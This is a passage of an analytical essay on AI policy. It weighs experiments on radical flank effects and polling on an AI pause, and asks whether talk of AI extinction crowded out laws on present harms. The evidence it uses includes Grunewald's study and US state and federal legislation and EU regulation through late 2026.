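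| No local data centre, or one with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centre, or one with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

The "ban" on more powerful AI was a pause, since it would last only until research proved such systems safe. If the same people answered both questions about it, at least 29 percent chose the ban when the alternative was no regulation, but chose standards when the alternative was the ban. They need not have changed their minds between questions, since they probably liked standards best, the ban second and no regulation least.

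A moderate proposal can therefore take support from a ban just by being available, which is roughly what Leahy and Gabe feared. But the proposal that won here was mandatory, and voters in the same poll preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent. The institute's report doesn't pair a ban with a voluntary company policy, so we can't tell which of those voters would prefer.

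### Experiments on other movements

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the help or harm that a movement's radicals do to its moderates. Herbert Haines coined the term in 1984 in a study of donations to American civil rights groups. According to Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate Black organisations because more radical ones existed. But it is hard to separate cause and effect using historical evidence alone, since activists may turn radical because moderates are already getting all the attention.

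Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two experiments that avoid this problem. They also separated a group's demands from its tactics. In the larger experiment, 1,656 people read about a climate group that wanted to end the use of fossil fuels, either over 15 years or within a year. In some versions its members marched peacefully, and in others they damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it out of 100. The table gives the average ratings of the moderate group:

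| First group's tactics | First group had a moderate demand | First group had a radical demand |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| Damage and stone-throwing | 73.5 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate one by about four points. Radical demands raised it by only half a point, and the published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −2 to +3. The other experiment, with 1,116 people and two animal rights groups, had similar results. Support for the moderate group was 5.25 out of 7 after radical tactics and 5.01 after peaceful ones. Radical demands had no significant effect.

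The top row of the table most closely matches a peaceful campaign for a pause. The moderate group did 1.8 points better when the peaceful group beside it had a radical demand, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A radical demand also reduces support for the group that makes it. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group was 4.46 out of 7 when it wanted better conditions on farms and 2.53 when it wanted people to stop using animals altogether.

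Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public pays more attention to what activists do than to what they say they want. But policy proposals may affect each other differently than activist groups do. In survey experiments on other American political issues, adding an extreme proposal made a milder one on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it. This is closer to the effect pause campaigners intend.

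In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, activists from the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. According to Social Change Lab, support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. Support tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

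The protests probably explain only part of that rise. On the survey's scales, each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would account for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in support. The COP27 climate conference was in the news at the same time and may have contributed. The researchers also couldn't control who noticed the protests, so people who followed the news more closely that fortnight may have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth for other reasons.

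Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative, and there was weak evidence that people who felt little connection to Friends of the Earth became more opposed to the policies. A campaign to pause AI could likewise make a moderate think tank more popular without increasing support for its audit bill.

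A much larger experiment found that extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports on 8,001 French citizens, some of whom learned about protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. Extreme protests reduced support for the activists and for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the most extreme protests reduced it the most.

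Smaller studies have mixed results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments with fewer than 500 people each. In one, the presence of radicals increased support for moderates, while in the other it reduced support for the radicals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two further studies, with 689 people in total, in which extreme tactics put people off the activists but not the wider movement. These results suggest that any help radicals give to moderate groups is small and unreliable, and there is little sign that they help moderate policies.

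### From climate to AI

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on AI. The AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between standards and a ban, but it didn't test whether hearing about a ban makes standards more attractive. Testing that would require showing a story about pause campaigners to a random half of the sample and then asking everyone about standards alone.

If tactics matter more than demands, peaceful marches for a pause shouldn't change support for audits much. Public support for safety standards is already so high that a pause campaign has little room to increase it. An effect on lawmakers would matter more, but these studies all measured the opinions of ordinary people or students. Legislators hear from lobbyists who have a reason to portray every safety group as part of the pause campaign. Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents who succeed in making this kind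 of link could cancel or even reverse the benefit to moderates.

But the public may not see a single movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among Hollywood writers striking over AI, residents fighting a data centre and researchers writing about superintelligence. A voter who doesn't connect a pause campaign with a proposal for audits has no reason to compare them.

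AI also differs from climate change in who is asking for restraint. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, whereas the radicals in the climate and animal experiments were activists attacking an industry. A company's lobbyist will find it harder to call an audit a disguised ban if its chief executive has asked for a slowdown. But voters who distrust AI companies may also distrust any rules those companies support, and many columnists that month called the warnings a sales pitch.

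## Have alternative policies lost ground in law and funding?

Almost nobody who argued over the distraction hypothesis in 2023 offered evidence. In *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, Grunewald (2023) looked for some and found no clear sign that current harms had lost ground by that December. Three more years of legislation make a better test possible. Most policies on present harms and most policies on catastrophic risk have gained ground since then. The main exception is broad regulation of algorithmic discrimination, which has lost a good deal of ground, though mostly when extinction was not much in the news.

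### Grunewald's five kinds of evidence

Grunewald looked at new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and the history of environmentalism.

His main policy example was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had complained, also in October, that talk of extinction shifts money and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference.

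The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the distraction hypothesis better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered all of democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. Grunewald counts this as some evidence of crowding out, but considers it weaker than the evidence from Biden's order, because governments tend to hold summits about dangers that cross borders. The organisers had said in advance that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

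In analyzing searches, he had to account for rising interest in AI of every kind. In his causal model, general interest in AI affects searches about extinction and searches about topics such as bias, and extinction searches may also directly affect searches about the other topics. If two weeks had equal interest in AI overall, but the second had twice as many searches about extinction and fewer about bias, the model would treat the drop in bias searches as the effect of extinction talk.

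The table gives some of his results in standard deviations. The middle columns show the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in extinction searches. The last column shows how searches changed after extinction became a big topic in spring 2023.

| Search topic | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
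| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender, a critic of AI hype | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

An effect of 0.3 is fairly small, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. Four of Grunewald's 14 estimates are distinguishable from zero, two positive and two negative. He names copyright as a possible exception to his conclusion, and AI ethics looks like a second, smaller one, since its interval also excludes zero.

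Copyright also had the largest actual increase of the 14. If the model is right, extinction talk held back a topic that was growing quickly anyway, which would count as crowding out. But the model is right only if nothing else links the two kinds of search, and Grunewald says something probably does. Searches for copyright also cover much more than AI, so a lawsuit over a pop song in a week without extinction news would push the estimate down even if extinction news had distracted nobody.

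As a check, he tested whether extinction searches also went with more searches for people who warn about extinction. They mostly did, by 0.1 to 0.3, but the estimate for Bender was higher than for any of them. Perhaps journalists covering extinction called her for the opposing view. That would raise her profile without necessarily doing much for laws on bias. He also found that Bender and two other well-known critics gained Twitter followers faster during or soon after the extinction coverage, but this too may not have done much for those laws.

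### Grants

Grunewald listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three organisations that work on present harms. They totalled $3.07 million in 2021 and $3.28 million in 2023, not adjusted for inflation. Ford awarded $2.43 million of the 2023 money in August, well after the spring's headlines, but MacArthur may have decided on its share before the headlines. In November 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, over 60 times the 2023 grants on his list, but did not say when they would spend it.

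These sums make a sudden collapse in funding unlikely, but a slower decline is still possible because foundations often take months to decide on a grant. The list also has no grants for work on extinction, so we can't tell from it whether money moved between the two causes. It would be better to track funders that support both, since a foundation that never considered extinction research can't have diverted money to it.

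Grunewald's comparison with environmentalism is also inconclusive. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. That share has fallen over the three decades in which climate change overtook air pollution as an environmental concern, though not in poorer countries. Grunewald points out that it could have fallen even if climate change had distracted people from air pollution.

He considers the five kinds of evidence weak individually but more persuasive together. One limitation is that all his evidence on AI ends within about seven months of the extinction statement. He also works in AI governance and discloses that he is closer to the people who worry about extinction. He has since said that the question isn't very important, because people who agreed on the size of each risk would have little left to argue about. That may be true of researchers, but legislators have to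 choose between bills whether or not experts agree.

### Where each policy stood in December 2026

The next table takes the policy options from the start and adds broad rules against algorithmic discrimination, because they have had the most trouble.

| Policy option | Status in the United States | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Bill | Sanders and Casar's bill would halt the most advanced development until federal rules exist |
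| Slowdown | Draft bill | The SAFE AI Act would allow limits on the growth of capabilities |
| Approval before release | Bill | The MONITOR Act would require it |
| Outside audits | State law, voluntary federal pledge | Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 |
| Transparency duties | State law | California, New York and Illinois |
| Liability | State law for some products, federal draft bill | Oregon lets people sue over chatbots |
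| Limits on particular uses | State law | Chatbots, health insurance, deepfakes |
| Broad discrimination rules | State law, since weakened | Colorado |
| Chip export controls | Federal rules | In force since 2022 |
| International treaty | Public calls for one on superintelligence | A former British minister proposed one in September |
| Existing law | The default for most uses of AI | Congress has added only narrow exceptions |

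The proposal to pause AI development has come further than its supporters could have expected in 2023. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced AI and create a federal department to license models afterwards. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison.

Having a sponsor doesn't mean a bill will advance in Congress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that senators of both parties said nothing would advance. Rick Scott, a Republican, listed other work Congress hadn't finished, including a budget.

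Bills about more ordinary harms had also stalled. As of August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed a Republican bill against AI impersonation fraud as only introduced. Congress has passed no bill about extinction, and the clearest recent federal success addressed a present harm. The Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, has since May 2026 required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours.

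Some bills in Congress deal with both kinds of risk. Senator Josh Hawley's bipartisan bill covers national security, civil liberties and labour protections. Solender reports that Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal used the September alarm to press for a vote on their AI legislation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft mainly about the most advanced models, would make companies disclose AI-related mass layoffs.

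### Three bills and a voluntary accord

By December, members of Congress had three serious proposals on the most advanced models, which Hashim and colleagues compare:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Federal control over release | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Approval required for advanced models | Binding standards, and power to block release |
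| Backers from both parties | No | No | Yes, with one Republican |

All three would leave stronger state laws in place. That is a big change from June, when the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. The SAFE AI Act's worst problem is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

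Outside audits have also advanced without Congress. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House accord in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines they have since agreed to. Each must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due a month later. The promises remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

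The companies don't all want the strictest version of these policies. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

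### What the states have passed

State legislators have been much more active than Congress. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, they introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. Engine, which lobbies for startups, puts the 2026 figure above 1,500 in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

Most of these bills did not concern extinction. The University of Florida Public Utility Center's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026) found that the most common themes in 2025 were government use of AI (223 bills), consumer protection (113), transparency and labelling (91), child safety (72), and biometrics and deepfakes (64). Few bills become law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* found that about 9 percent of the 210 bills that could affect private companies that year had passed both chambers or been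 enacted.

So present harms have not lost ground in state legislatures, at least as measured by the number of bills. There might have been even more of these bills without talk of extinction, but it is hard to argue that legislators stopped noticing these harms.

Laws on companion chatbots have gained the most ground. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 14 new laws on these or similar products by 1 July, eight from states under full Republican control and six from states under full Democratic control. Only California and New York had passed one the year before. Tennessee's new law makes it a serious felony to knowingly train AI for certain purposes, including providing emotional support. At least six new laws restrict how health insurers use AI, and California's governor had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits by mid-September,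 according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*.

Broad rules on discrimination, however, lost ground, and Brennen describes their "near total collapse". Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to manage the risk of discrimination, assess the impact of their systems and take reasonable care to prevent harm. Legislators postponed it in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to Engine, the replacement relies on notice and disclosure, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

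While Colorado was giving up its discrimination law, three other states were passing laws on catastrophic risk. A defender of the distraction hypothesis could cite this as evidence, but the decisions were made by different legislatures. A better comparison is between states that considered both subjects.

Connecticut looks most like a case of substitution. After two failed attempts at a broad law, its legislators passed a narrower one that covers chatbots, young people's safety and developers of the most advanced models. However, the part about advanced models only protects whistleblowers, so it is unlikely to have displaced much. New York is a counterexample because its Senate passed a broad anti-discrimination bill when the state already had a law on catastrophic risk. The bill, which would require audits of high-risk systems, went to the Assembly in June.

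Child safety is more likely than extinction to compete with discrimination for legislators' attention. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* predicted that chatbots would be a major subject for legislators in 2026, framed around children's safety. President Trump's order of December 2025, which set up the task force against state AI laws, gave legislators a practical reason to choose that subject because it exempted laws on child safety and data centre infrastructure. Legislators then passed many laws on both, though Brennen thinks these subjects would probably have attracted attention anyway. If the order did redirect legislators, it moved them from one present harm to another, through a legal threat rather than news coverage.

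### Europe's order of events

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and its strictest requirements were for present uses such as hiring. According to CSIS, European lawmakers scrambled to cover generative models as well after ChatGPT appeared. The final law, passed in 2024 after the pause letter and the extinction statement, kept the requirements for uses such as hiring and added duties for general-purpose models.

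The present-harms part has looked less secure since then. In November 2025 the Commission's Digital Omnibus package proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses. By the following spring, Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) listed the package's effect on the Act among three things companies should know about AI regulation. Meanwhile, the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. Although a critic might see the order she feared, with new models first and biased hiring software later, the Commission's arguments for the delay had little to do with extinction. They were about cost and competitiveness, since the Commission said that technical standards weren't ready and that European companies needed simpler rules.

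### Elections, lobbyists and China

The 2024 election is a simpler explanation for much of what policies on present harms lost in the United States. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had sections on bias and workers and also required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. If talk of extinction had been pushing bias off the agenda, the testing requirement should have had a better chance of surviving.

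The administration also targeted state laws on both discrimination and catastrophic risk. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) notes that the administration defended its plan to override state laws by pointing to "woke" ones, with Colorado's discrimination law and New York's catastrophic risk law as the examples. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's law, and a court paused enforcement before legislators replaced the law.

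Congress was less willing to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a moratorium on those laws. The moratorium would not have paused AI development, so the vote isn't evidence that senators oppose a pause. A second attempt to override state laws, through the annual defence bill, also failed.

It is unclear how much the administration's threats deterred states from passing AI laws. By 1 July, 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026, compared with 39 states and 121 laws by the same date in 2025. The number of states fell proportionally more than the number of laws, so the threats may have deterred some states but not others. Trump's order had threatened to withhold federal broadband money, and states that hadn't passed an AI law did have more of it at stake, averaging $921 million compared with $742 million for those that had. But Brennen calculates that the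 difference would reverse if California alone passed an AI law, as everyone expected it to, so the difference is weak evidence that the threat worked.

Lobbying explains some of the rest. Transparency and audits, the options that have done best, are acceptable to large developers. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing earlier bills like it. In contrast, the technology industry's trade association objects to broad definitions and expansive liability, according to Jones (2026) in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*. Its state policy director wants a single national approach that maintains America's ability to lead in AI. But lobbying can't be the whole explanation either, because Oregon let people sue over chatbots and Tennessee threatened developers with prison despite industry objections.

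Lobbying is hard to separate from the race frame because lobbyists use that frame. CSIS describes federal officials' fear of the costs of regulation, as well as a shift in international meetings from safety towards investment and adoption. Of the disputed frames, innovation and the race with China best fit the losses of 2025. But the same officials might have opposed regulation for ordinary reasons of party and ideology, and used China to justify their opposition.

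### Whether the timing fits

If extinction talk crowds out alternative policies, those policies should do worst when such talk is most common. Colorado passed its AI discrimination law in 2024, the year after the first big wave of extinction coverage. Legislators weakened it in 2025 and 2026, before the second wave. In March 2026, two months before they replaced the law, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy was asking why people had stopped talking about the AI apocalypse.

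Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model complicates this. It came in April, a few weeks before Colorado's legislators acted, and *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) links it to the White House's change of mind that spring. But the postponement the previous year can't have been a response to it.

The shift after Mythos also came before Coxon's resignation. The Washington Examiner reported the original FRONTIER Act, with its independent audits and transparency reports, in July, and Illinois legislators had passed their audit requirement by early that month. So audits were already gaining support when extinction returned to the front pages. They continued to gain support afterwards, and the December bills included licensing and liability as well as audits. The November elections may have helped, since Democrats will take control of Congress in January.
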